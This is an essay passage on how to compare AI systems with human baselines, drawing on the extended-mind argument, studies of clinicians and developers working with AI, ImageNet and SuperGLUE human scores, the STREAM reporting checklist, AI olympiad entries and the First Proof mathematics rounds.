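There is a philosophical argument for letting her keep it. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) compares three people fitting shapes into gaps on a computer screen. The first turns the shape in her head. The second can press a button that turns it on the screen. The third, some time in the future, has a brain implant that turns it as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work is plainly part of the third person's thinking. But the button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it does it outside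 the skull. They conclude that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

Players of the video game Tetris use a button like this to turn shapes. Clark and Chalmers cite calculations by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the head and about 0.3 seconds with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape just to find out whether it will fit.

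The other part of the argument, which Gertler considers more contentious, is about beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

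"The Extended Mind" does not count everything a person might look up as one of their beliefs. It counts what is in Otto's notebook because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at it easily, and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry at some point in the past, though it is less clear that this matters. According to the paper, the internet would usually fail several of these tests, but a colleague or an accountant could pass them, so one person's beliefs could be partly in somebody else's head.

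An AI model that a programmer uses all day might pass the tests of constant use and easy access. The test of automatic acceptance is more awkward, because if she accepts everything the model writes, she is more like Otto but contributes less of her own. She also can't have endorsed a new proof before the model wrote it. For these reasons, the model seems more like the Tetris button than Otto's notebook.

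One objection to counting a calculator as part of a person's mind is that her mind includes only what she can take anywhere. Clark and Chalmers reply that some people could always carry a calculator, and that the brain is sometimes unavailable too, for instance during sleep. But they agree that the abilities a person always has with her are interesting in their own right. This is enough to justify some tests without AI. For example, a school can accept that a calculator is part of a student's mind and still want to know whether she can multiply without it.

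### When both players use the same program

Canaan and colleagues call it absurd that this argument could end with one program choosing the moves for both sides. Such a match would be an absurd test of the person, because over many games, with the players taking turns to go first, each side would score about half the points whether the person was a world champion or had never played chess. But the result would accurately describe what someone with a chess program can do.

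If people may use some AI but not this much, an experimenter needs to distinguish helping a player from replacing her. One possible test is whether the person still chooses the steps. Someone using a calculator does, because she decides what to calculate, but someone copying a program's moves does not. *TasteVal* made roughly this distinction when it let a model write the experts' code but required the experts to design the experiments themselves.

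This works when the task divides neatly, but many tasks don't. Suppose a chess player asks a program for its three best moves and picks one. She makes the final choice, but the program has already rejected the other thirty or so. She could also ask it which of the three is best. An experimenter would have to read the whole conversation and decide how much of the thinking was hers.

The alternative is to measure how much the person adds to the program's own score. If the program solves 70% of the problems alone and 78% with the person's help, the person adds eight percentage points. Someone who only copies the program's answers adds nothing, so nobody has to interpret the conversation to work out what the person contributed. This seems the better test for most purposes, provided that the program gets the same time, harness and number of attempts in both conditions.

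The eight points don't measure her unaided ability, though. An excellent chess player may add nothing to a program far stronger than she is. A mediocre programmer may add a lot by noticing the one kind of mistake a model keeps making. The average also stays the same if she corrects 12 of the program's mistakes and spoils 12 of its right answers, even though she has changed 24 answers.

### Three baselines

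Experimenters therefore have three scores to compare with, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | Is the machine, or a person using it, better than people without AI? |
| People with AI | Could the machine replace people who already have AI tools? |
| AI alone | Does a person improve on what the machine does by itself? |

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, use two of these to decide whether an organisation should have people and AI work together. Let T be the result on a task when they do, H the result for the person alone and A the result for the AI alone. The two gains are

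gain over the person = average of (T − H)

gain over the AI = average of (T − A)

The organisation should keep the combination only if both gains are positive. It can also set a minimum for each gain, for example to cover the cost of paying a person.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers usually compare a machine working alone with people working alone. They want more tests of how much people can achieve with AI, partly because they fear that the usual benchmarks encourage developers to replace workers. Someone who disagrees with them about what developers should build would still need all three baselines.

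Kulveit and colleagues also make a more practical argument, citing research by Bansal and colleagues. It found that improving a model's accuracy when it works alone can make the people who use it do worse, because they find it harder to predict when it will be wrong. If so, an employer can't choose the best assistant only by how well each model does alone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests with real participants are slow and expensive, and would reserve them mainly for systems close to release.

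### What people add to a model

The two people who tried each task in *AppSci-Bench* used Opus 4.8 through the coding assistant Claude Code, while the same model worked alone in the benchmark's own harness. These are the average scores, out of 1, of the agents that each side built:

| What the agent had to do | People with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Check invoices against contracts | 0.99 | 0.72 |
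| Turn customer calls into records | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Find policy violations in documents | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Make slides | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Serve airline customers | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions about sales records | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Serve bank customers | 0.15 | 0.09 |

People were ahead on four tasks, although the airline result was practically a tie. Across all seven, they averaged 0.58 and the model 0.54. The better of the two people beat the model on six tasks, but this compares the best of two scores with an average. The model's average is also biased, since it includes only successful builds. People had up to four hours for each task, while the model's median build in this harness took about 13 minutes.

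Some of the people's lead may come from Claude Code. When Opus 4.8 worked alone in Claude Code, it scored 53% on finding policy violations, compared with 17% in the benchmark's own harness. Both figures average the lowest score from three builds on each test case, so the model's ordinary average in Claude Code must have been at least 53%, about the same as the people's 54%. On this task, the people may have added almost nothing. Claude Code wasn't better at everything, though, since one of the model's airline builds there failed completely.

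People seemed to be better at finding out what the customer wanted. The customer, a simulated business user, revealed details only when asked. People with the assistant uncovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone and 65% for the best model, Opus 5.

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI systems against the teams in a much larger contest. In October 2025, 29 teams with 80 members in total had ten days to solve 17 data-science challenges, such as predicting which patients would return to hospital. The teams could use any AI tools and make up to 100 submissions per challenge. After the contest, Luo and colleagues ran eight AI systems on the same challenges without human help. Five were models that wrote one program per challenge, and three were agents that could test and revise their work for ten minutes.

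The AI systems would have placed between 9th and 14th, all behind the eight best teams and ahead of the median team. The best agent scored 0.510, compared with 0.860 for the best team and 0.156 for the median team.

The median is so low partly because of the scoring. On each challenge, a team that came second out of ten would get 0.9, and a team that submitted nothing would get zero. The overall score averages six industries, so a team that won every challenge in one and skipped the other five would score 0.167, slightly above the median. A machine that attempts everything has a large advantage under this rule, so its rank doesn't show that it did better than the median team on the challenges that team attempted.

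Other conditions favoured the people. They had ten days instead of ten minutes, and the organisers designed the challenges so that standard methods would do badly. But some of the AI systems used models released after the contest.

Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. The best teams in the contest did outperform AI alone, but no group worked without AI, so the contest can't show that AI improved anyone's score. The teams' own reports suggest that people helped by working out why a method was failing and by rejecting the AI's bad suggestions. Some teams started with fully automatic agents and gave them up. These accounts are plausible, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a controlled experiment on how people worked with AI.

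### When help from AI isn't enough

Khosravi and Huo had all three scores for two earlier medical studies, one on chest X-rays and the other on melanoma, a skin cancer. They reanalysed 8,723 judgements in six settings. Clinicians and models stated the probability p that a patient had the condition, and each judgement was scored as 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient had it and 0 if not. For example, a clinician who said 80% would score 0.96 if the patient had the condition and 0.36 if not.

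The last column of the table divides the assisted clinicians' gain by the whole difference between clinicians alone and the model alone.

| Setting | Assisted clinician minus clinician alone | Assisted clinician minus model alone | Share of the difference closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, design 2, no patient history | +0.0056 | −0.0175 | 24% |
| X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.0024 | −0.0143 | 14% |
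| X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.0185 | −0.0246 | 43% |
| X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.0106 | −0.0157 | 40% |
| Melanoma | +0.0836 | −0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, with explanations from the AI | +0.0713 | −0.0328 | 68% |

The model scored highest, followed by the assisted clinicians and then the unassisted clinicians. Google's study of AMIE found the same order when it counted a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list. A hospital needs all three scores to see this order. If it compared only assisted and unassisted clinicians, it would correctly conclude that AI helps, and give it to everyone. If it compared only assisted clinicians with the model, it would correctly conclude that the clinicians were making the results worse, and consider leaving the diagnosis to the model.

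The two X-ray gains with patient history are small enough to be due to chance. The deficits against the model are clearer, although the smaller melanoma deficit is borderline. The six settings also come from only two studies, and some clinicians saw the same case more than once, so an earlier viewing may have affected a later judgement.

A clinician who copied the model's probability every time would have matched the model's score. That doesn't mean hospitals should tell clinicians to copy it, because the score covers only the stated probability. A clinician who makes sound decisions but is bad at putting numbers on her confidence would lose points. A clinician who always copied the model would also never catch its mistakes. In these studies, though, clinicians lost more points by ignoring or only partly following good advice than they gained by catching mistakes.

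The order can be quite different in other work. Khosravi and Huo cite a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, on which the agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and people with the agent solved 31.11%. The agent helped people considerably even though it solved almost no tasks alone.

### Who will work without AI?

These comparisons require people willing to work without AI, and such people may be getting harder to find. METR (2026) reports that this happened with software developers. In its first study, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second study that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers described their planned tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

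More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they worried about having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

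Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. With AI, five would take half an hour and the other five would still take an hour, so AI would save a quarter of her time. If she keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the study will show no saving.

The returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true effect is probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks are likely the ones that benefit most.

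The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem when it says that METR couldn't repeat its study because developers refused. Fifty-seven developers took part, and METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some might have agreed to work without AI for the old rate.

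This is one study of a profession that took up AI early, so we can't infer from it how hard it would be to recruit radiologists or accountants to work without AI. Even willing participants may be out of practice. If a developer hasn't written a program without AI for two years, her score may underestimate what people could do when they worked without it every day.

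## Designing and reporting a comparison

Suppose a botanic garden has 200 photographs of wild plants whose species it knows for certain, and wants to test whether an AI model identifies plants as well as people do. It has to make several decisions before anyone sees a photograph, and their order matters because the early ones settle many of the later ones.

### Two hundred photographs

The garden should first decide which question it wants to answer. It might want to know whether the model could take over identifications that botanists do now, or whether the model has learned more about plants than the botanists have. For the first question, both should have their usual equipment, so the botanists keep their field guides and the model gets web search. For the second, the garden should match conditions by removing both the field guides and web search.

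The garden then needs people who do that job, preferably not only its own staff, who may remember the photographs. It should pay them well enough to keep trying through all 200 photographs, perhaps with a bonus for each correct answer, and let them practise so that nobody loses points by misunderstanding the form. At five minutes a photograph, ten botanists would need about 167 hours in total, which costs roughly $6,700 at $40 an hour. Giving each botanist a random 40 photographs would cost a fifth as much, but the average would be less precise, and the garden couldn't compare individuals fairly or have all ten vote on the same photograph.

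Next, the garden fixes the tools, references, time and number of attempts. It must decide whether a botanist can phone a colleague or use a plant-identification app, which is itself AI. It must also decide whether the model can search the garden's own website, where the same photographs may appear with the plants' names. The garden should write down these decisions before testing, because afterwards it will know which side each one favours.

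The garden also needs a rule for turning several attempts into one answer. Both botanists and copies of the model can vote. The garden could instead count a photograph as solved if any attempt names the right species, but in real use somebody would have to recognise the right name among the wrong ones. The garden should also decide whether to penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong name.

These are invented results:

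| People | Conditions on both sides | People | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average visitor | No references, one answer | 22% | 81% | Model far ahead |
| Average botanist | No references, one answer | 74% | 81% | Model ahead |
| Average botanist | References, one answer | 86% | 85% | Too close to call |
| Best of ten botanists | References, one answer | 90% | 85% | Botanist ahead, perhaps by luck |
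| Five botanists voting | References, vote of five answers | 92% | 86% | People ahead |
| Any of ten botanists | References, any of ten answers | 98% | 91% | People ahead |

The third row is the relevant one for the garden, since it compares the model with a botanist the garden could hire. But the model's developer and a botanical society could each truthfully announce a seven-point lead, the developer for the model and the society for botanists. A reader who saw either announcement without the conditions could not tell why the two disagree.

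With 200 photographs and an accuracy of about 85%, luck in the choice of photographs can easily move a score by five points either way, so the one-point difference in the third row is almost no evidence of who is better. The garden can get a more precise answer by comparing the two sides' results on each photograph, because some photographs are hard for everybody.

The best botanist's score needs more caution because it may partly reflect luck. If all ten botanists had a true accuracy of 86% and made independent mistakes, the highest of their scores would still average about 90%. To test whether the best botanist is better than the others, the garden could pick the top scorer on half the photographs and use only that person's score on the other half.

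### One annotator's 5.1%

In the ImageNet challenge, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The widely quoted human error rate of 5.1% came from one man, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 images before labelling 1,500 for the test. A second annotator, who had practised less, got 12% wrong on a smaller set. In 2015 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% for their program and described it as surpassing human-level performance.

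The claim depends heavily on which human it refers to. The categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog, so an untrained person would probably have done much worse than Karpathy, while a dog breeder might have beaten him on the dogs. Several annotators working together might have beaten him on everything. Even against Karpathy the program's lead was uncertain, because his score, based on 1,500 images, has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. That margin covers only the choice of images, not how much people differ from each other, which nobody can estimate from one person.

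The program had probably reached the level of one well-practised annotator, which was still a considerable achievement. "Human-level" suggested something broader.

### People paid six cents a question

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found worse problems with claims that programs understood language better than people. They examined benchmarks including SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The human baseline had fallen to eighth place in the SuperGLUE rankings, and the best programs beat it on six of the ten tasks.

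On almost all the tasks, people and programs didn't answer the same set of questions. The programs answered every question, while the people often answered a sample of 100, which was only 3% of the yes-or-no questions. A random sample needn't favour either side, but it gives an imprecise score. People scored 89.0% on the yes-or-no questions and one of the leading programs scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the human score could easily be six points too high or too low, so this result couldn't show that the program was better.

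The human scores also mixed different kinds of baseline. For most tasks, researchers took the majority answer from a panel, often of five workers. For a task about word meanings, they averaged individual scores. On SQuAD1.1, a reading test, they treated one worker's answer as the human answer and marked it against other workers' answers. A worker could lose points for selecting a slightly different phrase, which Declerck and colleagues think probably made people look worse than they were.

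The pay that researchers disclosed ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. SQuAD1.1 paid $9 an hour and advised workers to spend two minutes on five questions, which comes to six cents a question. At that rate, workers had little reason to read a difficult passage twice. We can't tell how much this lowered the scores, because nobody gave the same questions to similar people for higher pay.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question was whether it was bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer was yes. A careful reader who answers no is marked wrong, while a program may match the official answer by picking up accidental patterns in the answers it was trained on.

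Today's models are far more capable than these language programs. The human scores are still flawed, though, and a developer who compared a new model with the old human baseline would repeat the same mistakes.

### A checklist for the report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard, has a checklist that would have exposed most of these problems. It covers tests of whether AI could help people misuse chemistry or biology, but most of its section on human baselines also applies to other subjects. Developers should describe how they recruited people and got them to perform well, how much time people had and spent, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the machine's. For the machine's score, developers should give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. The human score needs a measure of uncertainty just as much.

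The botanic garden's entry might look like this:

| What to report | The garden's answer |
|---|---|
| People and recruitment | Ten working botanists from six employers, none of whom had seen the photographs |
| Resources | Printed field guides, but no apps, internet or colleagues |
| Time | Ten minutes allowed for each photograph, five used on average |
| Getting people to do their best | $40 an hour, a $1 bonus for each correct answer, 20 practice photographs |
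| Result and uncertainty | Average 86%, individual scores from 81% to 90%, about five points either way from the choice of photographs |
| Differences from the model's test | The model could search the web, except for the garden's own site |

The last row shows that the two sides had different references. A comparison that gives each side its usual equipment allows this, but readers who want matched conditions can see that this test didn't have them.

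Developers who don't use a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer something else to compare the score with. The checklist also covers what result would have counted against the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance. Advance registration would make it harder to run several comparisons and announce only the most flattering. If publishing some details could help a criminal, developers can show them to an independent body and publish its statement instead.

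STREAM states that it assesses how a test is reported rather than the test itself. If Microsoft had reported every detail STREAM asks for about Karpathy, the baseline would still have been one man, but readers would have known that.

### Three years of olympiad entries

AI entries to the International Mathematical Olympiad show how much these details matter. Students have nine hours for the six problems and work without books or computers, while the conditions for the machines have changed every year.

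| Entry | Score, of 42 | Time | Tools and attempts | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 28 | Two to three days | Proof assistant and a search through many possible proofs, after people translated the problems | Two mathematicians, by olympiad rules |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 35 | The students' time limit | Ordinary language, several solutions explored in parallel | Olympiad coordinators |
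| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 | The students' time limit | No tools or internet, amount of computing undisclosed | Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI |
| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 42 each | A set limit, after the students had finished | No human help, number of attempts undisclosed | Olympiad organisers, by Xiaohongshu's account |
| Four other models, 2026 | 42 each | Chosen by the investor who ran them | Chosen by the investor | AI agents, according to one newspaper |

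In 2024 the machine scored one point short of a gold medal, but it took several times as long as the students. It would almost certainly have scored lower in the students' nine hours. People had also translated the problems into the proof assistant's language, although the assistant then checked the proofs with very little room for error. The 2025 entries had neither the extra time nor the translation, so their conditions were much closer to the students', but their developers still didn't disclose how much computing they had used. The organisers could confirm that Google's proofs were correct but, as the olympiad's president acknowledged, they couldn't confirm how any AI system had produced its proofs.

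The 2026 AI results are better than those of nearly all the students. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. The threshold for a gold medal fell from 35 points to 29, which suggests that most strong students found the 2026 problems harder, so an easier paper doesn't seem to explain the AI score's rise from 35 points to 42.

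Both companies announced their own results, and the description of the rules comes from Xiaohongshu. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) gives Xiaohongshu's account in more detail. Under the rules it describes, nobody could offer hints, edit answers or choose between the system's solutions. This rules out a human in the role of Tao's team leader, who picks the best of six scripts, but a system could still write a thousand solutions and choose one itself. The companies haven't published enough for outsiders to count the attempts or compare the computing.

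The other four perfect scores are weaker evidence. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and announced on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the marking. They may have marked correctly, but a model can accept a persuasive proof that has a gap, and one of the solvers came from the same company as the grader. A few experienced human markers could settle the matter in a day or two.

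### First Proof's first round

Olympiad problems have short solutions, and students train for years to find them. First Proof, a project started by 11 mathematicians, instead uses results that mathematicians have proved in their own research but not yet published, so a model can't have memorised the proofs.

In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could spend a week on ten such problems. *First Proof* (2026) set out no formal grading scheme and asked participants to share complete transcripts of their work with AI if possible. This was reasonable for an informal experiment, but the results were hard to interpret. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much of the work the AI had done and how much came from mathematicians guiding it.

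OpenAI disclosed some of this in *First Proof submissions*. For some problems, the company presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people. It also passed material back and forth between its model and ChatGPT to check and tidy the proofs, and conceded that the process wasn't as clean as a controlled evaluation. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the company first thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, then at least six, and that mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of those. The score was therefore uncertain, and even a certain score wouldn't have shown what the model could do by itself.

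The organisers changed the rules for the second round, which *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The table also includes the third round, held in October.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Time limit | One week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Human help | Possible, and hard to detect | None during the run | None during the run |
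| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Two or three expert referees for each solution | The same, with negative marks for wrong proofs |
| Best result | No official score | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In June, First Proof ran each system on its own rented computers and published the costs, logs and referees' reports. The organisers gave the solutions animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees didn't know which system had written which proof. Entrants had to use publicly available models, which excluded Google's specialised system Aletheia and an unreleased model from Anthropic (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The best result therefore came from one of four public systems, and the companies may have had better ones internally.

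### Six out of ten, compared with whom?

ProofCouncil, a harness built by a team led from ETH Zurich, had the best June score. It mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and had other models criticise its work. It solved six problems for $3,186, or about $530 each. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without the harness solved four of the nine problems the team could compare. That whole run cost $117, or less than $30 per solution.

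The comparison leaves out only problem 6, which ProofCouncil did not answer because OpenAI's servers repeatedly timed out. A customer would count that as a failure, but someone who wants to know what the system can prove would treat it as missing data, so the report should give both the score and the reason for the missing answer.

Even the score of six is not fully settled. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, put the best result at "six or seven", and First Proof's later announcement implies seven. The difference may depend on how many corrections a proof can need and still pass. Chance adds more uncertainty than this discrepancy does. If the ten problems were a random sample of similar ones, a score of six would be compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%.

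First Proof didn't ask any mathematician to attempt its ten problems, although Castelvecchi's headline has humans outperforming AI. The human score is ten out of ten because the organisers only accepted problems that their contributors had already solved. It is a union score for a panel of specialists, each of whom brought a problem from their own research. The machines had 24 hours, whereas the contributors to problem 5 needed four to five weeks and those to problem 6 worked for four to five months. The machines also had only one try, while each human solution was refereed by an expert before the test and some contributors revised theirs in response.

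The organisers had also tried the candidate problems on several AI models, for up to 30 minutes each. The models solved none of the ten that made the final list, and the organisers dropped two others whose answers followed quickly from published work. Screening problems this way is sensible if the aim is a hard test, but it makes the test harder for machines in particular.

The June result shows that specialists could still prove things that the best public system couldn't, but not that a single mathematician would have beaten the system on the same problems. These ranged from computability theory to von Neumann algebras, and one person with 24 hours would very probably have solved fewer than six.

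The choice of specialist also matters. The contributors to problem 1 took several days to solve it, but a referee thought that an expert who knew certain earlier papers could have done it in a few hours. Richard Schwartz, who contributed problem 2, expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof of a related conjecture would solve the problem fairly quickly, but thought that without that proof someone might work on it for years.

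Three systems solved problem 2, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. Some copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him for that part. The organisers had told referees not to fail a correct proof for bad citations, so these solutions passed. That is the right rule for measuring whether a system can prove a theorem, but a journal would probably have rejected the copied solutions for plagiarism.

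### Nine out of ten in October

The June score was out of date by October, when First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, had solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the June and October results, because the problems and the scoring had changed. It also cautions that the difference between nine and seven can't be attributed to the harness alone, since ProofCouncil used additional models and different tools.

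*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) adds that only three of the five October systems had web search switched on. Those three took the top three places. Search may have helped them, but all three also used Astra, so the scores don't show how much either contributed.

Referees now marked each proof from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its marks averaged at least 0.5. A blank scored zero. If a right proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system could expect to gain from submitting a proof only if the proof was more likely to be right than wrong. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. The harness MerLean solved four, so Siege did worse on the number of correct solutions. But Siege left mathematicians only two failed proofs to read, and a person who has to check every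 answer might reasonably care more about that than about one extra solution.

Leaving aside faults in citation and exposition, each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system, so the machines' union score was ten out of ten, the same as the people's. First Proof could get a more informative human score by giving mathematicians who hadn't seen the problems 24 hours to work on them, with the same access to the literature. The same referees would then mark their proofs without knowing who wrote them.
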